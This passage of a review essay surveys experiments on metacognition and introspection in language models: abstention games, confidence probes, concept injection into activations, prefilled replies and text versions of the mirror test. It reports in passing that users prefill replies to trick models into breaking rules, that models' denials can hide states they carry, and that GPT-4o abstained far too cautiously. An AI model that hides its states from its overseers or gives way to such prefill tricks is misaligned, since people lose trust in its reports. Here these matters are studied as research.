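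The researchers then intervened inside Gemma 3 27B, whose weights they could access. They averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence trials, subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence trials, and used the difference as a "confidence" direction. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without intervention, 7.0% when they added activity along this direction, and 66.5% when they subtracted it. The design resembles the experiments that disrupted parts of a macaque's cortex, but here the experimenters could either strengthen or weaken the supposed signal.

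It is less clear that the direction represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues picked the high-confidence and low-confidence trials by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the direction might instead encode a readiness to answer. If so, pushing along it would change how often the model abstains even if the model was not assessing its chances of being right. A statistical analysis attributed about two thirds of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to answering, which both interpretations predict.

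In a separate step, each model saw its first-round answer and rated how likely it was to be correct. These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. Yet in all four models, the ratings helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities and difficulty. Something besides the strength of the leading answer therefore seems to influence whether a model abstains. Kumaran and colleagues think this fits a second-order evaluation, though they acknowledge that it does not prove one.

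The models could also follow a rule about their confidence. When the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, it abstained more as they raised the threshold, but it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident in an answer, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%.

### Scores of later models

The newest models in Ackerman's study date from August 2025, and the conference slides list tracking newer ones as future work. Evidence on later models comes from other tests, which are not directly comparable with the Delegate Game.

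*AgentAbstain* (2026) gave models acting as agents a mix of tasks they should carry out and tasks they should decline. Its *d′* statistic measures how well a model tells the two kinds apart, regardless of how readily it declines. At a *d′* of 1, a model with no bias either way declines about 69% of the tasks it should decline and 31% of the others. At a *d′* of 2, the figures are about 84% and 16%. GPT-4o scored 0.99, GPT-5 1.39, Claude Opus 4.7 1.73, GPT-5.5 1.78 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.06. The improvement is large, but the tasks that should be declined are the same for every model, so a model can do well by judging the task without judging itself.

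Calibration has changed too. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a reasoning and web-search test in which models rated their confidence after each attempt. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku were overconfident, while GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5 Opus were underconfident. When GPT-5.4 gave its confidence as 25%, it had succeeded about 75% of the time. Its sensitivity could still be high if it gave even lower ratings when it failed.

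*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found that *sensitivity* did not rise steadily with capability. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-5 scored 0.919 and GPT-5 nano 0.644, but the small GPT-4.1 nano, at 0.873, scored higher than the more accurate GPT-4.1 mini, at 0.786. These rankings are uncertain because GPT-5 got about 94% of 108 questions right, which leaves only six errors for testing whether it was less confident when wrong. The questions were too easy for GPT-5.5, so measuring its sensitivity fairly would require harder ones.

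*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) is the most serious challenge to the idea that models monitor themselves. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer yes or no, before trying a problem, whether they could solve it. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes, as one would expect if they were all relying on the same cues.

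Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. A Claude model that predicts it can answer a question should do better on it than a Gemini model that predicts it cannot. But after the researchers adjusted for differences in overall performance, a model's greater confidence barely predicted whether it would do better. Claude's self-assessments matched Gemini's performance about as well as Claude's own. Shared gaps in knowledge, which the models might have from training on similar text, cannot explain this result, because the comparison depends on questions where the models disagree.

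Mathematics was an apparent exception. When asked whether they could solve a problem, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often went ahead and solved it. Moran and Whiting discount this because they define the ability they are testing for as self-assessment without attempting the task. That is a strict requirement, since according to Proust, people's own feelings of confidence come from attempting an answer. The results are strong evidence against relying on the confidence a model states in advance, but weaker evidence against the choices in the Delegate Game, which depended less on surface cues than stated confidence did.

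### What a model learns from its own record

Researchers can also train a model to predict its own success. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten fairly small models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine or arithmetic. Before answering a question, a model had to predict its accuracy, meaning the probability it would assign to the correct option.

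Untrained models wrote their predictions as percentages, which barely correlated with their accuracy (*r* = 0.04). After training, the correlation averaged 0.73 on question categories left out of the training. Some of the improvement may come from the change of format, because the trained models no longer wrote out their confidence. Instead, a probe, which is a small added component, turned their internal activations into a number.

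The researchers then compared the predictions with another quantity, the consistency of the model's answers:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's answer, which is −Σ *p* log *p* summed over the options' probabilities *p*. Dividing by log *M*, the highest possible entropy, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally probable and 1 if the model would give the same answer every time. It does not depend on which option is correct.

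| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Consistency | Accuracy if A is correct | Accuracy if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70%, 20%, 5%, 5% | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Suppose a model has the probabilities in the bottom row and the correct answer is B. It will answer A, and so be wrong, almost every time. A prediction that tracks accuracy should be close to zero, while one that tracks consistency should be high.

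On unfamiliar topics, the trained models predicted a high chance of success on many of the questions where they made these confident, repeated errors. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical subjects and tested on others, such as ophthalmology, its predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). A graph of its predictions against its accuracy was U-shaped, because the model predicted success both on questions it reliably got right and on many it reliably got wrong. Its predictions never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower.

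Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with predictions correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test used multiplications by a single digit, which closely resemble the additions, subtractions and harder multiplications used in training. When models trained on arithmetic took the science and medical tests, their predictions also followed consistency. Across all the tests, the further a question was from the training material, the more the predictions tended to follow consistency instead of accuracy.

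Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person metacognition, because the model detects something about its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person metacognition, because an outside observer could also learn from a model's record that it is bad at long multiplication. To check that the probe was not just copying the final token probabilities, they trained new versions with the probe halfway through the network. The predictions became less accurate overall. They still followed consistency, but largely stopped tracking accuracy on arithmetic.

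It makes sense that consistency is the signal that transfers, because a model has no access to the truth. If its training text contained a common mistake, it may repeat that mistake as consistently as it would a true statement, and it would be unfair to expect it to detect an error that has no internal sign. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they perceived also followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

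Tracking consistency looks like the monitoring half of procedural metacognition. But the probe's output did not control anything, and the modified models could no longer answer questions. The study shows that a model contains information about consistency and that training can extract it, but not that a model without that training uses the information to make decisions.

### How the controls compare

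The experiments with animals suggest four checks on these results.

| Concern | Control in animal tests | Nearest control for language models | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue learning | Make the same stimulus easy on one trial and hard on another | Statistical allowance for topic, wording and difficulty (Ackerman; Kumaran and colleagues) | Partly |
| Transfer | Change the task after training | Several question sets (Ackerman; Yax and colleagues) | Partly |
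| Feedback | Delay rewards and pool them over several trials | No marks for the model's own answers (Ackerman; Kumaran and colleagues) | Yes during the test, but not in earlier training |
| Response competition | Ask for the decision before the test, or for a bet after the answer | Separate the decision from the answer (Ackerman) | Partly |

Cue learning is the hardest explanation to rule out. A written question always carries clues to its difficulty, whereas a picture can look the same whether or not a monkey remembers it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model may become more reliable without any self-knowledge by lowering its confidence on questions that look hard. Statistical controls can remove only the clues that researchers think to measure. The best evidence against a pure cue explanation is that GPT-4o's confidence on a particular presentation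 of a question predicted whether it abstained, and the question's average difficulty added little to that prediction. A stricter test would teach different facts to two copies of the same model and then ask both the same questions. If each copy declined the questions that only the other had learned to answer, the wording could not explain the difference.

On transfer, Ackerman found no overall difference between factual and scientific questions or between the two answer formats, but individual models often succeeded on one question set and failed on another. The consistency signal that Yax and colleagues found carried over from arithmetic to medicine. However, the models were predicting their performance on multiple-choice questions in both cases, so this is a smaller change than moving a monkey from a perceptual task to a memory task.

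The Delegate Game controls for feedback better than many animal experiments do. A model's weights stay fixed during the game, and it never finds out which of its own answers were right, so it cannot learn as it plays which kinds of questions it should answer itself. Ackerman concedes that some developers may have taught their models during training which kinds of questions they are bad at, but thinks this is unlikely to explain success across so many providers and on such obscure facts. In the Yax study, the training consisted entirely of feedback on accuracy, so the accuracy tracking it produced is the kind of learning that the animal experimenters tried to exclude.

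Response competition is a particular problem when "delegate" or "abstain" is an option alongside the answers, because the model can choose it merely because no answer is strongly favoured. Ackerman therefore made a version of the game in which the model first outputs only its decision and sees the question again if it chooses to answer. The models selected for this version generally still showed the effect, but it was smaller. Hampton's macaques faced a stricter test because they decided before the answer options appeared. A model has to read the question before it can judge its chances, and it may begin to favour an answer as it reads.

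The confidence ratings that Kumaran and colleagues collected are more like the macaques' bets, because the model gives them after it has chosen an answer. But the model earns nothing for accurate ratings, whereas a macaque that bet high on a wrong answer lost three tokens.

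## Can a language model's reports about its own states be checked?

Unlike macaques, language models will describe their inner workings when asked. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The last of the six steps it listed was reading the poem aloud several times and adjusting the rhythm until it felt right. The model could not read aloud, and it was not a type that drafts and revises before answering. Its account would fit a human poet and probably came from human writing.

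Even a true report may not depend on the state it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard type of language model, because it learned to in training. It would give the same answer whatever was going on inside it. To check a report, a researcher has to find out whether the report would change if the state did.

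### What should count as introspection?

Comșa and Shanahan call a model's report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report. Their example is sampling temperature. A model has no direct access to this setting, but a high temperature makes its word choices more random and its writing odder. The model can then infer the high temperature from the odd writing in its context window. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, and note that, on some accounts, people also learn about their own minds by interpreting themselves much as they interpret others.

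Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could read the same text and draw the same conclusion. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person learns that they have a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but they have not introspected. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to use a process that is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is needed because researchers can record a model's activations, so the model can have an advantage only by getting the information with less computation.

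Song and colleagues tested the temperature example on four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. They asked each model to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures), and then to judge whether its own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. Other models judged a sentence's temperature as accurately as the model that wrote it.

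However, none of these judgements was better than chance, so there was no knowledge for the writer to have an advantage in. The experiment shows that the reports were unreliable. The argument against counting a *reliable* report of this kind as introspection is the thermometer argument, which seems right. If a second model can learn as much from the same sentence, asking the first one about itself provides no extra information.

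Researchers have looked for such an advantage elsewhere, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed. It describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own token probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

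Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think that even a real advantage over outsiders would not be enough to show introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a model's activity passes a threshold. The rule could be very accurate, but it would only react to the activity without monitoring the model's states. For introspection, they require second-order computation, in which one representation is about another. Carruthers requires much the same of animals.

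*Emergent Introspective Awareness*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sets four conditions for a model's report about its own state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state, and that influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also have represented internally that it was in that state before reporting it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and finish the sentence with "love" only because it tends to say that word. The report is accurate but fails the fourth condition, because the model did not represent that it was thinking about love before saying so.

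| Definition | A model infers its temperature from its own odd sentence | A fixed alarm reports any unusually strong activity |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Introspection | Introspection |
| Song and colleagues | Not introspection | Introspection, if outsiders need more computation to find out |
| Lindsey | Not introspection | Unclear: the alarm might count as registering the state |
| Singh and colleagues | Not introspection | Not introspection |

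### Planting a thought

Lindsey's way of checking reports is concept injection, in which the experimenter puts a known state into the model and then asks about it. It works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations just before it responds to "Tell me about bread", and do the same for many other words.
2. Subtract the average for the other words from the activations for "bread". The difference is an activity pattern that represents bread.
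3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
4. On injection trials, multiply the pattern by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at one layer. On control trials, add nothing.
5. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
6. Count a success only if the model claims to detect a thought before it mentions the concept, and then names the concept correctly.

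Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the most effective strength, about two thirds of the way through the network. The released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, so lucky guessing does not explain the successes.

The sixth step matters because injection makes a model more likely to write about the concept. A model that had already written three sentences about bread could infer the injection from its own text, as in the temperature example, but a model that says "yes" before mentioning bread cannot have done so. It might still say "yes" only because that lets it talk about bread, so Lindsey also tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The success rate was similar, at 18% of 50 trials.

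The wording of the question made a large difference. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes on 42% of injection trials and 20% of control trials, but just two of the 50 answers under injection suggested that it was aware of the planted concept. Detection also depended on the type of pattern. Random patterns had to be much stronger before the model detected any of them, and even then it detected only nine in 100.

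### Noticing a disturbance without knowing its content

Lindsey's criterion combines detecting a thought with naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) scored the two separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts into two large models with public weights.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate at any layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
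| Highest rate of correct naming at any layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms on control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The percentages exclude incoherent answers, and Qwen's two peaks come from different layers. There are also few control trials. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce no false alarms in 30 of them about one time in five.

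Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it. If a model partly detected the planted concept, its wrong guesses should be related to it, but the usual wrong guess was "apple" whatever the concept was. This argument is slightly circular because the grader accepted loosely related answers, such as "weather" for "lightning", as correct, so any wrong guess was bound to be unrelated. But the lenient grading also strengthens the conclusion, because the rate of correct answers stayed below 14% even with related answers included.

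Three more experiments distinguished detecting an injection from naming the concept. In the first, the researchers put the concept into the conversation by making the model's previous reply a single word, such as "Bread". This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. In the second, they stopped the injection just before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but at the middle and later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. The third measured how far into its answers Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words in, while correct names came later, an average of 43 words in for injections at one layer.

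All three results fit a two-stage account, in which the model first detects an anomaly and then says the noun it produces most readily, usually "apple". If the injection continues for long enough, it pushes the model towards the planted concept, which the model then names correctly. Some of the correct names in Lindsey's experiment may have arisen this way, so they are weaker evidence of introspection than the "yes" that came before them.

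### Asking after the pattern has gone

In these experiments, the pattern was usually still present while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, however, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an opening exchange with a fixed reply, then stopped the injection before asking whether the model had detected a thought. A language model stores some intermediate results for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. The words of the exchange were the same with and without injection, so only these stored results could give the model a clue.

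With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, along with a summary of Lindsey's findings. With these additions, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

The model's intermediate layers favoured "yes" more strongly than its answers did. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64 and then fell sharply. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in their larger models. This suggests that a model's denial can hide information the model carries, although a probability read from layer 60 is not itself a report by the model.

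The researchers also asked the model to pick the planted concept from a shuffled list of nine. In the best condition, its late layers carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which concept it was, roughly enough to narrow nine candidates to three. Those layers identified "programming" on 99.9% of trials and never identified "cats" or "bread".

This looks like a counterexample to the claim that models detect a disturbance without its content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a planted pattern can leave traces that steer a later choice without the model recognising them as traces, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. In the condition with the most information about the concept, the model detected injections no better than chance, so here too information about the concept can be present when the model can't detect the injection.

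### A push towards "yes"

An injection might also disrupt the computation and raise the entropy of the answer, spreading probability more evenly between "yes" and "no". Because these models nearly always say "no" by default, this would produce more yeses on injection trials but not on control trials, which would look exactly like detection. Alternatively, the injected patterns might favour "yes" whatever the question.

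The usual control is to inject the same patterns and ask a question such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Lindsey found that the injections did not increase "yes" answers to such questions. In the Qwen experiment, they changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers.

This control is weaker than it looks. Going from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82. If the probability of "yes" to the underwater question starts at one in 100,000, the same increase in odds raises it only to about 0.08%, which is too small to notice. Questions that the model finds confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids, are a better comparison because their answers are easier to shift. The injections shifted those answers by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions by more than they shifted the answer to the question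 about injected thoughts.

In a small model, a general push toward "yes" explains the apparent detection of injected thoughts. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, which seemed to detect injections with up to 97.3% accuracy after an adjustment for its preference for "no". The researchers compared the scores the model computes for "yes" and "no" before it turns them into probabilities, which avoids the problem with lopsided answers. At the setting with the highest accuracy, injection moved the gap between the scores by 3.19 for questions about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for factual questions whose answer was no.

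A general push toward "yes" does not explain the larger models' results as easily. Lederman and Mahowald found that on trials where Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B denied detecting anything, injection had often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" in the middle layers. On plain factual questions, injection made "yes" less likely relative to "no".

Questions with the same framing gave less clear results. The researchers told Qwen they would give it the sensation of having hands on half the trials. At one of the settings where detection worked best, the injected model said 29% of the time that it could feel hands. On 16.3% of coherent trials, it also agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the detection rate at the same setting, so an increased tendency to answer "yes" probably accounts for some of the detections but not all.

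At many other layers, Qwen claimed that a *different* model had received an injection about as often as it claimed this of itself. At the better layers, it made the claim more often about itself, and Lederman and Mahowald had once taken this gap as a sign that the model had direct access to its own states. They became less confident when they found that a longer prompt about Qwen itself reduced detection as much as asking about a different model did.

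Hahami and colleagues injected a pattern into one of ten sentences and asked the small Llama model which one. It answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after the early layers. Because these weren't yes-or-no questions, a preference for "yes" can't explain the results, but a disturbed sentence might simply stand out from the others.

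In *Mechanisms of introspective awareness* (March 2026), Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of the network responsible for detecting injections. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' summary, one set of internal features in Gemma 3 27B produces a default "no", and an earlier set suppresses the first when an injection is present. When Macar and colleagues removed the activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. This suggests that post-training makes models deny things they could report. However, Macar and colleagues found no detection in models that had not been through post-training, so post-training also seems to produce the ability.

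A default answer that evidence can override is more specific than a general rise in entropy, but it could still be an elaborate version of the alarm that Singh and colleagues describe.

### Overwriting a concept already in use

In July 2026 Anthropic published experiments that replace one of a model's own concepts instead of adding a foreign one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a way to find, for each word, the activity pattern that on average makes a model more likely to say that word later. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was strong just before the answer, and the model said "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with an equally strong one for "rugby", the model said "Rugby".

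Across 14 categories, such as countries and animals, a swap brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers on 88% of trials. Some of this success is expected, because the researchers chose the patterns for their tendency to produce words. In a more informative test, they made concept patterns by Lindsey's method and split each into two parts, one that they could build from the word patterns and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation in the whole pattern, yet swapping it brought the new word into the top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size.

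The model's answer therefore depends on a small, identifiable part of its activity, which is strong evidence of a causal link. It is less clear that the answer reports a choice the model had already made. The researchers changed the pattern at every token, so the model may have picked a sport only when it had to name one.

They also repeated the injected-thought test, but this time they began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought and left it to supply the content. Its default guess was "elephant", much as Qwen's was "apple". When they planted "lightning" while the model read the question, it said "lightning" where it had to name the thought and nowhere else in its answer. This tests whether the model can name a planted thought, but not whether it can notice one. The result also resembles Lindsey's example of the model that fills a gap with "love", although here the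 planted word affected the answer only when the question called for it.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work for general readers, describes an experiment in which researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude said "French" when asked to name the language, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. This complicates any check on self-reports, because a report can depend on one internal state, as a causal definition requires, and still be wrong about the processing that guides the model's behaviour.

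### From planted thoughts to ordinary ones

Injected patterns don't occur in normal use, so a language model's ability to detect one may be weak evidence of how it monitors itself the rest of the time. Singh and colleagues make the best case for doubt, pointing out that "someone altered my activations" and "something here is odd" are true on exactly the same trials in Lindsey's test, so a model that can detect only that something is odd will pass.

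To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of the original test, often classified these trials as injections. This mistake is understandable when the only other option is that nothing happened, since the prompt presumably did fill the model's activations with the concept. But the models still failed when they could choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and neither. Llama was near chance and mostly chose altered activations, while Qwen mostly chose neither. Similarly, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that they had retrained its weights, which suggests that it could not identify what they had done to it.

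These were not the models that did best in Lindsey's study, and another of Lindsey's experiments supports the opposite conclusion. Lindsey injected an unrelated word while Claude models read a sentence. All of the models could copy out the sentence in some trials and, in others, name the injected word well above chance, so they had not simply mistaken the injection for text. However, they did not have to say where the word came from, which is what Singh and colleagues' models got wrong.

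Even a model that could identify injections perfectly might report its ordinary states inaccurately. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation of the results is a collection of separate, narrow mechanisms. A mechanism that detects an injected "bread" would then not help the model identify whether its answer about medicine was a guess. Earlier work by Lindsey and others found that a model's mechanism for recognizing familiar people and things seems to work separately from the one that retrieves facts about them. A model could therefore report that someone is unfamiliar without monitoring any attempt to retrieve facts about them.

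The best argument on the other side also starts from the fact that injections never occur in training. Whatever detects them must therefore have developed for another purpose, and Lindsey found a plausible one. Users can write part of a model's reply for it, sometimes to trick it into breaking its rules, so a model benefits from recognising words that are not its own. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 what word came to mind when it read a sentence, replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident.

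Lindsey then repeated the test but injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the word. The model now more often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the pattern afterwards, during the question, did not have this effect. The model was evidently checking the word against what it had computed earlier, not just against the visible text. Another model reading the same conversation could not have made this check, so the result also meets the spirit of Song and colleagues' proposed definition.

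This is better evidence of ordinary self-monitoring than detecting injections, because the model disowns a word it did not choose even when nobody has tampered with its activations. The injection only shows what that judgement depends on. Singh and colleagues could reply that the model is checking how well "bread" fits the context, which any text predictor has to do, without representing an intention of its own. The check was also most sensitive at an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts, so the two probably rely on different mechanisms.

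The experiments on macaques' brains suggest a more direct test, because the monkeys had to judge their own memory, not whether someone had disturbed their brains. An experimenter could likewise inject patterns that worsen a language model's answers to some questions but not to equally hard ones. If the model's stated confidence fell only where its answers got worse, even when the prompt never mentioned an injection, its reports would track how well it was doing the task.

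## Can a system without a body take a mirror test?

A mirror shows a chimpanzee parts of its body that it cannot see directly, and Gallup put a mark there for it to find. Because a language model has no body, researchers who want to give it a mirror test have to choose substitutes for the body, the mirror and the mark, and what a pass means depends on those choices.

| Test | Body | Mirror | Mark |
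|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out its own writing | The model's style | A passage with no author's name | None |
| Finding edits to its own story | The model's style | The edited story | The edited passage |
| Screenshots of the conversation | The model's side of the conversation | The screenshot | None |
| Simulated robot | A robot the model steers | A simulated mirror | The robot's colour |
| Simulated hand | A body with a movable hand | A simulated mirror | A mark on the body |

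The mark is the easiest part of a mirror test to leave out. If it is missing, a subject can claim a reflection as its own without using the reflection to learn anything about itself.

### Recognising its own writing

In the simplest text version of the mirror test, a model reads a passage and says whether it wrote it. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as recognising one's own traces without contextual memory. A person may remember writing an old letter, but a model in a new conversation has only the passage to judge from.

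Early results conflicted. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) had models write summaries and then try to recognise them. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that several models recognised their own summaries without special training, including the small Llama 2 7B. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also tended to prefer them.

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson et al., 2024) based its test on the security questions banks use. A model wrote questions meant to help it tell its own answers from those of other models. A panel of models answered them without being told their purpose, and the first model then tried to pick out its own answer. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the study found no consistent self-recognition, because the models chose the answer they judged best.

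That habit can produce either a pass or a failure. A strong model that always picks the best answer will often pick its own and seem to recognise itself, while a weak model with the same habit will score below chance. The preference may not depend on authorship. Wataoka and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten larger models on passages the same ten had written. Each model had written 100 passages of 100 words and 100 of 500 words. When asked whether they had written a passage, the models were right 82% of the time on the shorter passages and 72% on the longer ones. Always answering no would have been right 90% of the time, because each model had written only a tenth of the passages.

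Those averages alone don't show that the models lacked the ability. A model that claimed to have written 80% of its own passages and 20% of the rest would be fairly good at telling them apart, yet its accuracy would be only 80%. The F1 score is more informative because it combines the share of a model's claims that are correct with the share of its own passages that it claims. That model would have an F1 score of 44%, and one that claimed every passage would score 18%. None of the ten models tested reached 30%.

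When the models had to choose a passage's author from a list of all ten models, they were right 10 to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. At least 94% of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the passages. Their written reasoning often linked good writing with those names. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out its own name because it believed GPT-5 had not been released. A model can therefore fail this task because it doesn't know what its makers call it, even if the passage seems familiar. But that can't explain the poor results on the yes-or-no question, which required no names.

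### What the model recognises

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) found much better self-recognition in Llama 3.1 70B, using one-sentence summaries of news articles. The model gave a probability of 85 to 88% that it had written its own summaries, and near zero for summaries by people. But it was about as confident that it had written summaries that actually came from its base model, the version before post-training.

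G. also had the model write in character. When it returned to its ordinary manner, it claimed the summaries it had written as a librarian with a probability of 89%, but those it had written as a pirate with a probability of only 5%. A model playing a pirate claimed a dragon's summaries with a probability of 97%. Llama therefore mostly recognises the manner of a character, usually the assistant that post-training produced. This is an unreliable way to identify one's own writing, because a writer can change style and others can imitate it.

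The model classified famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare, as text it had not written, even though it could easily predict their wording. Predictability alone therefore does not explain which texts it identified as its own.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured how certain each model was about the next token as it read all the answers. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. This shows that a model processes its own text differently, but not that it can use the difference to identify whose text it is reading.

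A chimpanzee may recognise its reflection by matching the movements it feels to those it sees. Another experiment by G. and Lindsey is similar. They asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its reply with "Haggis is". They then asked Llama whether someone else had written the opening. On the five topics where Llama reliably detected planted openings, it gave a probability of 56 to 99% that someone else had written them.

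The researchers next replaced what Llama had stored while reading the request with what it would have stored for a request about haggis. The probability fell below 1% on four topics and to 16% on the fifth. Llama was evidently comparing the opening with a topic it had already chosen, much as Claude did when Lindsey planted the word "bread". Recognizing its own style would not be enough for Llama to pass this test, because the planted openings were its own answers to other requests.

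The closest text equivalent of Gallup's mark is an edit to a model's own writing, because the model has to find something that was not there before. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story and another rewrite part of it, then asked the first to find the altered part. Across six models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was always above chance but varied greatly between pairs of models. Any careful reader might notice a passage in a different style, so to show self-recognition, the first model would have to find the edits more reliably than an equally capable model that had not written the story.

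### Labels and screenshots

Authorship is much easier to work out in most conversations because hidden markers divide the text into messages from the user, the assistant and the system, which supplies the developer's instructions. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same message under each of these labels and asked 25 models who had written it. Seven models recognised the message as their own when it had the assistant label. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 77% under that label and at most 7% under the others.

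A model did not need to have written a message to claim it. In six of the seven models, the researchers found a small part of the internal activity that differed depending on whether a message was labeled as the assistant's or the user's. When they replaced the assistant version's values with the user version's, the models almost stopped claiming the message. The reverse change made them claim user messages more often, though the size of the effect varied widely. In some models, these changes also affected which role the model took in a guessing game that never asked about authorship.

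Relying on a label is a sensible way for a model to keep track of a conversation, but it is more like finding one's name on the cover of a diary than recognising the handwriting. If the label is visible in a mirror test, the model could pass without recognising its own writing.

In a screenshot test that circulated on Twitter, a user sent models screenshots of their conversation and asked them to describe the images. Most soon identified the conversation as the one they were in, and the user called this passing the mirror test. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *chatgpt can learn indirect control* pointed out that ChatGPT seemed to succeed only when the screenshot included its name beside the reply. The main problem is that even without a name, a model can match the words in the screenshot to the conversation in its context window. A short program that compares each new message with its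 own last message could do that too.

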